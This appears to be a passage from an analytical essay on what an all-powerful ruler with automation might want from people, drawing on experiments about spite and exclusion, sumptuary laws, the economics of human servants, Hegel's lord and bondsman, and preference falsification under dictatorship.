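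In 2009 Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh tested whether people would destroy someone else's money when they had nothing to gain and no injustice to correct. Each player in a pair could destroy some of the other's money. In one version, chance also destroyed money, so victims could not tell whether their partner was to blame. Players in this version destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions, but much less often when the victim would know. Some people apparently enjoy harming others but don't want to be caught. A ruler whom nobody could punish would not have to hide the harm, although one who wanted people's affection might.

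In 2011 Abbink, David Masclet and Matthijs van Veelen found that people burned more of a victim's money when they were already ahead of the victim than when they were behind, and were especially likely to burn it when both started with equal amounts. This fits a desire to be in front. However, the pattern changed when the researchers presented the same outcomes as a choice between two ready-made distributions, so it cannot reflect a fixed preference about who has how much.

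As in the games about control, the sums were small, and players may destroy money because they have nothing else to do. But Bereket Kebede and Zizzo (2015) ran a money-burning game with Ethiopian farmers and found that villages where people burned more money had adopted fewer agricultural innovations. Farmers may be slow to try new methods if they expect their neighbours to resent their success. The study shows only a correlation, however, and poor harvests could also make neighbours more resentful.

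Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2014) ran a game in which players were ranked by sums of money that rose in one-dollar steps. Each player had to give two extra dollars to the person just above or just below them, and giving the money to the person below would put that person ahead of the giver. Most players still gave to the poorer person, but those in second-to-last place were the least likely to do so, because it would put them last. The researchers called this last-place aversion. They also found that Americans who earned just above the minimum wage were less likely to support raising it than those who earned less or somewhat more.

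Later evidence for last-place aversion is mixed. A 2016 project led by Colin Camerer repeated eighteen economics experiments and found no statistically significant effect in the one taken from this study. Another explanation is that people dislike upsetting an existing order, whatever their own place in it. Wenwen Xie and colleagues (2017) asked people to redistribute money between strangers, and found them reluctant to reduce inequality if the transfer also made the poorer person richer than the other. Since the people deciding had no place in the ranking, fear of coming last cannot explain their answers. Either motive could help a ruler keep an underclass, because many people far below the ruler might still oppose raising those beneath them.

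### If enforcement cost nothing

No government has ever had both machines that make nearly everything and machines that can watch everyone, so the rest of this section is inference from the older cases.

Automated enforcement would remove one of the reasons sumptuary laws ended. In the table above, the law fails at an income of 60 because commoners can afford to evade it and inspection costs 10. If machines inspected for free and never missed a violation, the same law would hold commoners to 1 unit of silk instead of 25. A ruler who controlled the machines that made the clothes might not need to inspect anyone, because the machines could be programmed not to make banned clothes. Many colour photocopiers already will not copy banknotes. People would still look for unregulated ways to show off, as the Japanese did in the 1680s, but a ruler with capable AI could probably spot each new fashion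 and ban it.

Abundance could make sumptuary laws either less or more likely. A ruler who owned almost everything could outspend everyone else as easily as the Medici did, and so might see no threat that called for a law. However, spending on silk does not set anyone apart if machines make it available to whoever asks. A ruler who wanted reproducible goods to show rank would have to make them scarce, and a ban does that however cheap they are to produce. If both the ban and the ruler's own purchases cost almost nothing, the choice between them would depend on how much the ruler enjoyed the distinction and how much they minded its effect on others.

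The history gives some reason to expect that the bans would apply mainly to visible things. Sumptuary laws dealt with capes, weddings and funerals, and almost never with medicine. This fits Solnick and Hemenway's finding that people are less competitive about health and safety. Reserving purple silk for the royal family in 1483 did little harm to an English farmer, and a modern ruler could reserve a colour or a title with similarly little harm to everyone else. But the Wildberg widow lost her poor relief because of what her children wore. Where one authority sets the rules on dress and also controls access to food, a person who breaks a trivial rule can lose something they need to live.

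People slightly below a ruler might also press him to pass such laws. In Württemberg, Ogilvie found that courtiers wanted rules to set them apart from everyone outside the court, townsmen wanted rules to set them apart from villagers, and employers wanted to control what their servants wore. English members of Parliament lobbied for stricter laws in the late fourteenth century. A ruler may be too far above his subjects to care who wears silk, but an official who is only a little richer than his neighbours has much to lose if they catch up. By granting him the sole right to wear something, the ruler would reward his loyalty while spending little, though the neighbours would lose the right to wear it.

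## Human service as a status good when machines make everything else

A ruler could make plentiful silk scarce again by banning it, but it may be easier to show rank with something machines cannot make more of, most obviously other people's time. Every household could have a machine that cooks perfectly, but there are not enough people for every household to have twelve human cooks.

### When goods cost nothing

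In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces any good or service for free. At first only some people have one. Whatever the machines make becomes cheap, and work they do not yet do becomes relatively expensive. Something similar has already happened to string quartets. They still need four players, as they did two hundred years ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Later everyone has a machine, and prices fall to zero.

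A pair of Prada trainers that now costs €870 would impress nobody if machines could make an identical pair for anyone who wanted one. Alfano and Maffettone assume that people would still want to outrank each other and would do so through what they consume. People would therefore look for goods that took something scarce to make, such as human time. A hand-sewn shirt would show rank because somebody had spent a day sewing it. Shirtmakers already offer to embroider initials on machine-made shirts to make them look handmade.

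Alfano and Maffettone expect people to keep working for each other after they no longer need to. A tailor who could get goods for free might still sew in exchange for someone else's time. They also expect people to keep using money, because a singer who wants a shirt may not find a tailor who wants to hear her sing.

Alfano and Maffettone's argument depends on people continuing to compete through consumption, when they could compete at chess or gardening instead. The rich could also collect other scarce things, such as original paintings. Alfano and Maffettone concede that the argument fails if the machine can copy human beings, since human time would then be as plentiful as the other goods it makes.

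They treat the result as good news for workers, and among equals it may be. But a ruler with 10,000 attendants working eight-hour days takes up 80,000 hours of other people's time a day and has at most 24 to give back. The ruler would have to pay with something else, and goods would be useless as payment if everyone owned the machine. A ruler who wanted a large retinue would therefore have a strong reason not to let everyone own the machine.

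### Paying for a human being

Imas makes a similar forecast on different grounds. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the person providing a service is part of its value, and includes teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and performers in it. Coffee is easy to automate, but Starbucks decided that cutting staff in its shops had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas claims only that this kind of work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that workers will keep their current share of total income.

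Rich people may eat out because they dislike cooking, so spending figures cannot show that they care about rank. Imas's evidence about rank comes from experiments on exclusion. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) proposes that people get more enjoyment from having something when others want it and cannot get it. In the first experiment, participants stated the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the study. When the researchers announced that they would bar randomly chosen members of the group from buying one, those who could still buy offered nearly 50 per cent more, although the random exclusion gave them no information about the T-shirt's quality.

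They then auctioned the T-shirt. When two people in a group of six were barred at random from bidding, the other four bid nearly 60 per cent more on average than people in groups where all six could bid, although they faced less competition. This did not happen when the bidders knew that the people barred wanted the T-shirt less than they did. In an anonymous online study with an art print, people also offered more when more of the others might be barred, unless they knew that those others cared less about the print. Nobody would know who owned the print, so they were not showing off to each other.

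Imas's essay says that exclusion roughly doubled what people would pay. The published paper reports smaller increases for the T-shirt and for the print in its last experiment, where the median offer rose by 50 per cent. Even the smaller effect is large for a T-shirt. If people feel the same way about human attendants, a ruler would enjoy having them more because other people wanted attendants and had none.

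In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked whether things made with AI can be exclusive in the same way. People bid for art prints that the researchers described as involving more or less AI. According to Imas's summary, being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art but 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated art. He suggests that people think AI work could always be produced again. His summary gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

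Other experiments find that people value a work less simply because they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which the same paintings got lower ratings for beauty, profundity and worth when labelled as AI-made, and one in which this happened even though participants said they could not tell the works apart. According to Columbia Business School, participants in experiments by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar valued art with an AI label 62 per cent lower than art with a human label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* adds that people valued a work with a human label more when they compared it with works labelled as AI-made. Human attendants might gain in the same way if every home had mechanical ones. But people may admire a painting for the effort and mind behind it, and an attendant who holds a door open shows little of either.

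The strongest case against the forecast is Philip Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). Trammell, who had also raised the objection about new goods, points out that enjoying a human service takes up the customer's own time. Suppose an hour with a human performer is worth 1 to someone and an hour of the best machine-made entertainment is worth q. Inventors will keep raising q, and once it passes 1, that person will spend no time on human performers, even if they perform for free. Trammell gives the example of rich people who prefer self-driving taxis and would not take a taxi with a driver even if the ride were free.

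This is a good reason to doubt that concerts will take over the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that retinues will. A ruler can listen to only one singer at a time, but a thousand attendants can stand in a courtyard all day without taking up any of the ruler's attention.

Trammell also thinks that the rich will come to compete by owning companies, sports teams and rockets, because people who spend their money on entourages fall behind those who invest it. That may well happen among rival billionaires, but a ruler with lasting control has no rivals to fall behind and can afford to spend some money on servants.

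### Servants and slaves kept for show

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that medieval lords fed crowds of retainers because they could do little else with the produce of their land. Once merchants offered them luxuries, they gave up a year's upkeep of a thousand men for, perhaps, "a pair of diamond buckles". If machines made diamond buckles free, a lord who wanted to stand out would have a reason to keep retainers again.

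Those men also fought, so they were not only for show. In 1507 Henry VII's judges fined Lord Bergavenny £70,650, far more than he could pay, for illegally keeping 471 of them. Footmen in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain are a better example of display. Employers dressed them in expensive livery and paid more for tall ones, though short men could do the same work. Parliament taxed male servants as a luxury from 1777. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that the idleness of such servants was useful to their employers, because only a rich man could afford to waste so much labour.

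Some societies also kept slaves for status. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson describes the Tupinambá of coastal Brazil, who brought captives home from war. The captives lived in the village, sometimes for years and often with a local wife, before the Tupinambá killed and ate them in a ceremony. Patterson argues that the captors had no economic motive and valued a captive as living proof of his captor's courage. He thought that masters in many other societies drew honour from their slaves.

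Pure cases like this are rare and hard to establish. On the north-west coast of North America, chiefs sometimes killed slaves or gave them away at feasts to show they were rich enough to lose them, and earlier scholars concluded that slaves there were mostly a mark of rank. The anthropologist Leland Donald argued in 1997 that they also did much of the hard work, such as fetching wood and water. Most slaveholders in history wanted labour, which a ruler with machines would not need. Such a ruler's only motives for keeping slaves or servants would be those of the Tupinambá and the footmen's employers.

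### The price of being waited on

A ruler could simply hire people, and the price would depend on how well they lived without the job. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from an income of y is ln y, and that working as an attendant would lower it by v, because the hours are dull or the bowing is humiliating. They will accept a wage w if

ln(y + w) − v ≥ ln y

so the lowest wage they will take is

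w = y(e^v − 1)

If v is 0.5, the wage has to raise the server's income by about 65 per cent. A person with an income of 1 will serve for about 0.65, and a person with an income of 1,000 will want about 650.

Suppose the ruler has an income of a million and wants 10,000 such attendants. If everyone else has an income of 1, the attendants cost 6,500, less than 1 per cent of the ruler's income. If everyone else has 1,000, they cost about 6.5 million, and the ruler can afford only about 1,500 of them. If the ruler's income had also risen a thousandfold, all 10,000 would cost the same share of it as before. So a ruler who wants many servants has a reason to keep an income many times higher than other people's, even if the ruler never compares fortunes and doesn't mind others being rich.

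The history of domestic service broadly fits the formula. In 1901 more than a million people in Britain worked as servants, and by the 1960s most families that would once have employed them had none. Wages in shops, factories and offices had risen, and many women preferred those jobs. Vacuum cleaners and washing machines also reduced the need for servants.

The formula depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra income. The table gives the lowest acceptable wage for v = 0.5 under different assumptions about how satisfying an income of c is.

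| Satisfaction from income c | Lowest wage when y = 1 | Lowest wage when y = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| c (every unit counts the same) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ln c | 0.65 | 650 |
| −1/c (rises towards a ceiling) | 1 | No wage is enough |

In the last row, a person with 1,000 already has nearly everything that money can buy, so no sum makes up for the bowing. This case is closest to Alfano and Maffettone's world of free goods. People who have enough would be the hardest to hire, and a post-scarcity ruler could easily give everyone enough.

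People also differ in how much they mind serving. Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a million people with incomes of 1,000 each. A ruler who needs 1,000 attendants can hire the people who mind least for about 1 unit each. A ruler who wants half the population has to attract people with a v as high as 0.5, which means paying half a million people 650 each if everyone gets the same wage. A small court would therefore stay cheap however rich everyone became. A ruler who wanted attendants who hated the work would save little this way, because the cheapest attendants are the ones who don't mind it.

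The income y in the formula is what a person has without serving, and it need not come from work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, a post for the company Mechanize, argue that full automation will make wages collapse, but that living standards will rise sharply because people will have other income, such as from investments. If they are right, people's ability to refuse to serve would depend on what they owned, since they could not rely on finding another job.

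### Service without the wage

A rich enough ruler could pay attendants whatever they asked, and each would judge themselves better off than if the ruler had wanted no attendants. But the ruler could get the same service for much less by making people worse off if they refused.

Suppose everyone has an allowance of 1,000 and the ruler can cut it. With log satisfaction and a v of 0.5, a person would rather serve on 1,000 than be free on 600, so the ruler can get a servant without paying a wage by threatening to cut the allowance by 40 per cent. If the threat always works, the ruler never has to carry it out, and a visitor would see prosperous people who seemed to serve by choice. Keeping people poor is therefore only one way to make service cheap. Another is to let them be rich but keep the power to cut their allowance.

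Rulers have turned to compulsion before when labour became expensive. In 1349, when the Black Death had pushed up wages in England, Edward III ordered able-bodied people under sixty who had no land or trade of their own to work at the old wages for anyone who required them. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that this is a general tendency. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers would rather farm for themselves than for a lord, so landowners who want labour have to stop them from leaving. Russian landlords did so in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

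Scarcity of labour alone does not decide whether people are forced to serve. In England the attempt to hold wages down failed within a few generations, and serfdom faded away, partly because workers could run off to a lord who paid more. A single ruler of the whole society would have no competing lords, and would have machines to find runaways. But such a ruler would have less reason than the lords did to compel people, because if they refused he would lose only the pleasure of being served.

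Honours are another way to get service without paying a wage. At Versailles, Louis XIV would let a favoured courtier hold a candlestick while he undressed for bed, and noblemen who had servants of their own wanted the privilege. Holding the candlestick showed that a man was close to the king, who could give him offices and pensions. An honour costs a ruler nothing, and only the ruler can supply it, so it might attract even people whom no wage could hire. It would attract them less if the ruler had nothing else to give.

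### Artificial attendants

Machines could save people from all of this if a ruler would accept them as substitutes, which depends on what the ruler wants from an attendant.

Machines would provide more comfort than human servants. A mechanical valet never sleeps, gossips or steals, and most rulers would probably be glad to have one. A machine could also satisfy someone who only wants the feeling of giving orders, as computer games already do for many people on a small scale.

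A ruler who wants to impress onlookers would have more trouble. If anyone can have a thousand mechanical courtiers, having them is no more impressive than having electric light. Imas and Madarász make a similar point about diamonds. A fake diamond can look just like a real one, but its owner gets no pleasure from other people's longing for it, because nobody longs for a fake. If the courtiers looked perfectly human, the ruler could deceive visitors for a while, but visitors who knew such machines existed would soon stop being impressed by anyone's courtiers, human or not. A ruler with human courtiers would then want proof that they were human, as art buyers want papers for a painting.

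A ruler who wants to be above other people cannot get that from machines. The students who paid to set a partner's pay lost nearly all interest when a charity took the partner's place, which suggests they wanted to affect a particular person. Simulated citizens who argued, hoped for favours and sometimes rebelled might come closer to satisfying such a ruler. In 1974 Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He expected them to refuse, because people want to do things, not only to feel as if they were doing them. Someone who wanted to rule would refuse a simulation for the same reason.

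Habit may also matter. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, and many did not want to leave. A ruler who had spent a lifetime among human courtiers might despise artificial ones, while a grandchild who grew up with artificial ones might see no need for humans.

The better an artificial subject substitutes for a human one, the more doubtful it is that the substitution does any good. A doll that bows cannot be hurt, but it is a poor replacement for a person who could have refused. An artificial subject that could resent an order or feel proud of a favour would be a much better replacement, but it might have interests of its own. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has feelings. If artificial subjects did have them, the ruler would still be dominating subjects with feelings, and there could be far more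 of them than human subjects because a ruler can copy a program.

Designers could try to avoid the problem by making subjects that love to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that this can be permissible, since such a being gets what it wants from serving. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue instead that anyone who makes a machine with the moral standing of a person should give it self-respect and the freedom to reject what its makers want. A ruler may also value engineered devotion less than devotion from someone who had other options. Such a ruler would want either artificial subjects who could refuse or human ones, and the people living under that ruler would have reason to hope for the artificial ones.

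### Service that degrades nobody

Plenty of service humiliates no one. A surgeon serves her patients and usually outranks them, and a famous tenor is richer than most of the people he sings to. For jobs that people enjoy, v is negative. At a v of −0.1, a person would give up nearly a tenth of their income to do the work, much as amateur actors pay to hire a theatre. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what is left when machines can do everything else, and a world in which people nurse, teach and sing to one another does not sound bad. Alfano and Maffettone add that workers with free goods could turn down dull or unsafe jobs because they would not need the pay.

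The objection is right about most services, and it shows that the problem comes from what the buyer wants. A patient wants to get better, and loses nothing if the surgeon is rich and can resign tomorrow. An audience usually likes a singer more for being in demand. But if an employer would be disappointed to learn that his footman had a bigger house than he did, he is buying the footman's lower position along with his work. A ruler could let everyone else grow rich and still have plenty of performers and carers, but not plenty of people in a lower position.

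The buyer's motive matters less when the worker can leave. Someone who owns a house and the machines to supply it can take a job as a royal footman out of curiosity and quit after a month if the master is unpleasant, but someone living on an allowance that the ruler can cut does not have that choice.

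## Whether forced deference can satisfy a desire for recognition

Forced deference is worth less than voluntary deference to someone who wants recognition. Recognition depends on the judgement of the person who gives it, and a footman who cannot resign reveals little about his judgement by bowing, even if he bows as low as a footman who is free to leave. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the best-known version of this argument in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). If it is sound, a ruler who dominates everyone cannot get recognition from any of them.

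### Lord and bondsman

Hegel makes his argument in a few dense pages of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (the title of an older English translation) about a fight between two people.

1. Nobody can become fully conscious of themselves as an independent person on their own. They need another person to acknowledge them.
2. The other person is independent too, so the acknowledgement has to be that person's own act. Each must also give the other what they ask for themselves.
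3. When two people first meet, neither acknowledges the other. Each tries to prove that he is more than an animal clinging to life, and does so by risking his life in a fight.
4. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody to acknowledge him.
5. The fight therefore has a useful result only if one of them prefers life to victory and submits. The winner becomes the lord and the loser his bondsman.
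6. The bondsman acknowledges the lord and works for him, but the lord does not acknowledge the bondsman. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal".
7. The lord wanted acknowledgement from an independent person, but has made the only candidate dependent on him. He has not got what he fought for.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A lord can order his bondsman to call him a great man, but then the lord is in effect praising himself. Hegel writes that what the bondsman does "is properly an action on the part of the master".

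The bondsman, meanwhile, has felt the fear of death, and by working he learns to control his impulses and to make things that last. He discovers in those things that he has a mind of his own.

Some recent scholars doubt that Hegel was writing about social relations, and read the lord and bondsman as parts of a single mind. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, compares the passage with Hegel's other writings and concludes that it does concern real domination, although history was not Hegel's main interest there. In the other writings, citizens overcome the relation by recognising one another as equals under law. Siep criticises Hegel for assuming that every state must begin with a fight for domination, since Locke had already pointed to peoples who chose their leaders by consent. This criticism does not affect the last step of Hegel's argument, which does not depend on how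 the lord came to power.

### Kojève's master

The passage owes much of its fame to Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, he translated the passage and added his own comments in square brackets to separate them from Hegel's text. In these comments, he calls the master's position an "existential impasse" and claims that recognition can satisfy the master only if it comes from someone he considers worthy of giving it. The master regards the slave as an animal or a thing, so the slave's recognition cannot satisfy him.

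Hegel's text gives a different reason, which is that the bondsman is dependent. Either reason can apply without the other. Suppose a king captures a poet whose judgement he reveres and orders him to write an ode. The king cannot trust the praise because he forced the poet to give it. A film star who despises her fans has the opposite problem, because their praise is freely given but she thinks they have no taste. A ruler who forces deference from people he looks down on has both problems, and solving one would still leave the other.

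Kojève also made the fight the beginning of all human history and the slave the hero of that history. In his account, the master can be killed but never educated, while the slave transforms the world by working and so will one day rule it. Arthur (1983) describes this as a quasi-Marxist reading that puts the passage at the centre of Hegel's book. According to Siep, Hegel did not think of capital and labour as lord and bondsman.

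Kojève's prediction that the slave eventually prevails over the master would give people under a post-scarcity ruler little reason for hope, because the slave prevails through work, and machines would be doing the work.

### Where masters found honour

In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson rejects the impasse on historical grounds, arguing that masters usually got the recognition they needed from other free people. Almost all large slaveholding societies had many free people who owned no slaves, and these people usually made up most of the population. Even the poorest of them took pride in not being a slave, and in doing so they accepted the masters' idea of honour and looked up to the masters as the people who had most of it.

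On this account, a master could gain honour even if the slave's opinion did not count. A large retinue of slaves raised a Roman's standing among his peers, much as liveried footmen later impressed an employer's guests. Power over slaves also gave masters a sense of their own importance from childhood. Patterson cites the historian John Hope Franklin, who argued that slaveholders in the American South drew their sense of honour directly from the degradation of their slaves.

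Roman masters wanted kindness from their slaves that force could not produce. The philosopher Seneca distinguished the service a slave had to perform from a kindness done voluntarily, and Patterson thinks Seneca spoke for his class. But masters who wanted voluntary kindness still kept their slaves.

Patterson found something close to Hegel's impasse in a few places where nearly all free people were masters, such as the plantation islands of the Caribbean. The only people who could look up to a master there were other masters and the slaves he despised. Masters either gave up any claim to honour and indulged their appetites, or made a fortune and went back to Europe, where free people would admire it. Patterson thinks this largely explains why so many successful planters were absentees, although yellow fever and malaria were also good reasons to leave.

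His history supports Hegel's second step, because masters got their honour from people who were free to withhold it. It refutes the idea that domination is self-defeating, since a master can dominate some people and get recognition from others. A ruler of a billion people could leave a thousand of them free, win their admiration and dominate the rest. The thousand might even admire the ruler more for dominating the others, as the free poor admired the great slaveholders.

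A ruler with lasting control might find it harder than a Roman did to keep a free audience. A Roman senator could not enslave a fellow citizen who laughed at him, because the law protected citizens and other senators had power too. The ruler's thousand would know that they were free only as long as the ruler allowed it, so they would have a reason to flatter. To make their praise worth having, the ruler would have to give them protection that no ruler could later take away.

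### Why nobody can order esteem

The social theorist Jon Elster reached a similar conclusion about commands without relying on Hegel. *States that are essentially by-products* (1981) describes states that come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends, so trying to bring them about prevents them. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and nobody can obey an order to be spontaneous. *Sour Grapes*, Elster's book on irrationality, extends the idea to commands, attempts to impress people and what he calls the impotence of power.

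It is hard to command esteem because a threat gives people a reason to look admiring, but no reason to think the ruler admirable. Similarly, if a gunman promises to spare anyone who believes that the moon is made of cheese, his victims have every reason to want to believe it but no evidence that it is true, so they can only pretend.

However, the argument does not rule out indirect methods. A person who cannot fall asleep by trying can take a pill, and a ruler who cannot order people to admire him can do something admirable. If he ended malaria, many people would sincerely admire him for it, including some he would jail for disobedience. Elster also warns against assuming that someone must have produced a state like sleep or admiration on purpose. For example, the ruler might wrongly credit his parades for his popularity.

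People also want different things when they want respect. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds in 1977. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, such as a surgeon's skill. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to what someone is when deciding how to act. A surgeon shows it to a convicted thief by asking his consent before she operates, whatever she thinks of him. Darwall's term is narrower than Hegel's idea of recognition, because the surgeon can respect the thief in this way even if he doesn't value her judgement.

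Force spoils both kinds of respect, in different ways. Compulsory praise for a ruler's poems is not an appraisal of the poems. People who obey out of fear do take the ruler into account when deciding how to act, but as a danger, the way a hiker takes account of a cliff. A ruler who wanted only to be respected as a person could give up power and get that respect from strangers, since most people give it to others every day. Admiration would require judges who were competent and free, but the ruler would not have to treat them as equals in rank, just as a violinist can value a critic's praise without thinking the critic should share the stage.

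Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, argues that the older idea of respect was hierarchical, and that Enlightenment thinkers, especially Kant, made the decisive shift to the egalitarian idea that people deserve respect simply as people. A medieval lord who wanted his tenants to honour his rank might have been puzzled to hear that he lacked their respect for him as a fellow human being, and a ruler with similar views would not miss that respect either.

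### Recognition as an equal or as a superior

Building on Hegel and Kojève, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama distinguished two desires for recognition. *Identity and the End of History* (2018) traces both to what the Greeks called thymos, the part of the personality that feels pride, anger and shame and demands that others recognise its dignity. Isothymia is the desire to be recognised as the equal of other people, and megalothymia is the desire to be recognised as their superior.

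Hegel's argument applies fully to isothymia, the desire to be recognized as an equal. A person cannot satisfy this desire by making others his inferiors, just as he cannot make someone his friend by ordering it.

Megalothymia takes more than one form, and force can satisfy only some of them. A chess champion wants other strong players to admit that she is better than they are. Their admission is worthless to her unless they could have beaten her, so forcing it would be useless. A conqueror who enjoys seeing a proud enemy kneel does not need the enemy to think well of him, and may enjoy the kneeling more because the enemy hates it. First Things' *Masters and Slaves* describes Kojève's masters as trying to make the defeated agree inwardly that the masters ought to rule. Force cannot produce that agreement, but it can satisfy a ruler who wants only the kneeling.

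Isothymia also matters to the ruled. Fukuyama argued in his 1992 book that the passion for equal recognition does not necessarily fade with material abundance and may grow stronger. If so, people whose generous ruler gave them everything machines can make could still resent having to receive it from a superior.

### Praise under threat

When people fear the consequences of speaking honestly, they hide what they think, so a ruler can look popular until just before he falls. The economist Timur Kuran called this concealment preference falsification, and Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, gives it as one reason large social movements, such as the French Revolution and the Arab Spring, surprise people.

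The effect on the value of praise is easy to calculate. Suppose a share s of courtiers admire the ruler and all of them say so, while a share q of the others say so out of fear. If a courtier praises the ruler, the chance that he means it is

s / (s + (1 − s)q)

Suppose 30 per cent of courtiers admire the ruler. If a fifth of the rest pretend to, about 68 per cent of the praise is sincere. If all the rest pretend to, 30 per cent is sincere, which is what the ruler would have guessed before anybody spoke. The sincere admirers then have no way to show that they are different.

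The economist Ronald Wintrobe opened *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship, by writing that dictators have enormous power over their people but cannot use force or money to find out whether the people genuinely worship them. Discussions of the dilemma usually concern the ruler's survival. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines it and states it as the claim that repression makes an autocrat less secure by reducing information about discontent. A ruler with machines for guards might survive without that information but would still not know whose praise was sincere.

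Researchers have tried to measure how much public support is pretended. Henry Hale's *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade* studies the jump in Vladimir Putin's popularity after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It combines a survey of the same people before and after the jump with a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. In a typical list experiment, half the respondents see the names of three public figures and say how many they support, but not which. The other half see the same list with the leader added. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.9, about 70 per cent support the leader, because the averages differ by 0.7. Hale found that three quarters of those who rallied to Putin were pretending to at least some degree.

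That figure covers only the people who changed their answers. Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in early 2015 to estimate Putin's support among all Russians, and found it to be around 80 per cent, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. So autocrats can have a great deal of sincere support, as well as supporters who are pretending.

### Why personality cults persist

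Most dictators demand a lot of praise, even though fear may make it uninformative. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and required people to know his book to get a driving licence. According to Brian Klaas's *How to Build a Cult of Personality*, he also closed all the rural hospitals, arguing that the sick were more likely to recover in the splendour of his capital.

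Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, explain why a ruler may want praise that he does not believe. Most people find it unpleasant to say things they think are false, but it is less unpleasant for those who are loyal to the regime, because they are pretending less, and for those with few scruples. The dictator can therefore learn something useful about people he might appoint from whether they take part in his cult.

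Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose praising the ruler has the following costs.

| Person | Cost of ordinary praise | Cost of absurd praise |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 1 | 2 |
| Cynic | 3 | 6 |
| Honest sceptic | 8 | 16 |

If a post at court is worth 5, a ruler who demands ordinary praise for it will keep out the honest sceptic but not the cynic. Absurd praise would keep out the cynic too, so the ruler has a reason to demand that people credit him with miracles. But if the post is worth 7, the cynic will praise the miracles as well. The more the ruler's favour is worth, the less he can learn about people's sincerity from what they say to get it.

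The ruler may not mind hiring the cynic. Crabtree and colleagues note that loyalty and unscrupulousness may be useful in different jobs, and a man who will say anything may be well suited to running the secret police. The cult then works as a hiring test, and its persistence does not show that rulers find forced praise satisfying. The model covers only people close enough to the dictator to get a job from him, so it does not explain why drivers had to study Niyazov's book.

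In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), her study of the cult of Hafez al-Assad in Syria, the political scientist Lisa Wedeen suggested an explanation that covers ordinary people. Official rhetoric called Assad the country's "premier pharmacist". Few Syrians believed this, but they acted as if they did. By making them repeat obvious nonsense, the regime showed everyone how completely it could make people obey.

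A ruler whose officials and soldiers were machines would have nobody to hire and little need to frighten anyone. If such a ruler still wanted statues and miracles, it would most likely be because he or she was vain or enjoyed seeing people submit.

### What AI would change

A ruler could try to solve Wintrobe's problem by using AI to search everyone's messages, faces and voices for sincere admiration, but even a good detector would make many mistakes if few people were sincere. Suppose 5 courtiers in 100 admire the ruler and the detector judges each courtier correctly nine times out of ten. On average it would label 4.5 of the 5 admirers sincere, but also 9.5 of the other 95, so about two thirds of those it labelled sincere would be pretending. And if people knew about the detector, they would guard their faces and diaries too.

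The ruler could learn more by making honesty safe. Machines could collect opinions and report only the totals, as a list experiment does, if people trusted them not to report names. But learning how many people admire the ruler would not increase the number, which might be low.

Machines could also do the praising. The psychologists B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found in 1997 that people enjoyed praise from a computer even after being told that it had nothing to do with their performance. Machines could give a ruler far better flattery all day. It would cheer the ruler up, but it would not be recognition, since the machines would praise whoever controlled them. Kojève's complaint that the master gets recognition only from a thing would be literally true. An AI that judged honestly would be more like the critic whom the violinist respects, but only if the ruler could not retrain it after an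 unfavorable judgment.

Most troublingly, a ruler could use AI to shape people so that they sincerely admired him. John Stuart Mill described a version of this in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that most men wanted the woman closest to them to be "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used the whole force of education to make her so. AI tutors with detailed knowledge of each child could presumably do this more thoroughly, and drugs or genetic changes might go further.

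Whether admiration that a ruler has shaped counts as recognition depends on how the ruler shaped it. It is better to ask whether the admiration would fade if the ruler stopped deserving it than whether the ruler influenced the admirer, because everyone is influenced by someone. A grown daughter's respect for her mother still has value even though her mother brought her up, and a music teacher who shapes a pupil's taste makes the pupil's praise worth more.

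People who had learned the truth about a ruler who ended malaria would pass this test, since they would think less of him if he began starving villages. Their admiration would be recognition even if the ruler had made sure that every school taught about malaria. People who had grown up on invented stories would be sincere, but they would be admiring a fictional character rather than the ruler. People whose admiration came from a drug would go on admiring the ruler whatever he did, so their admiration would not be a judgement of him. What they did would really be the ruler's own act, as with Hegel's bondsman. Many cases would fall between these, such as people whose tutors said only true things but left out the starving villages.

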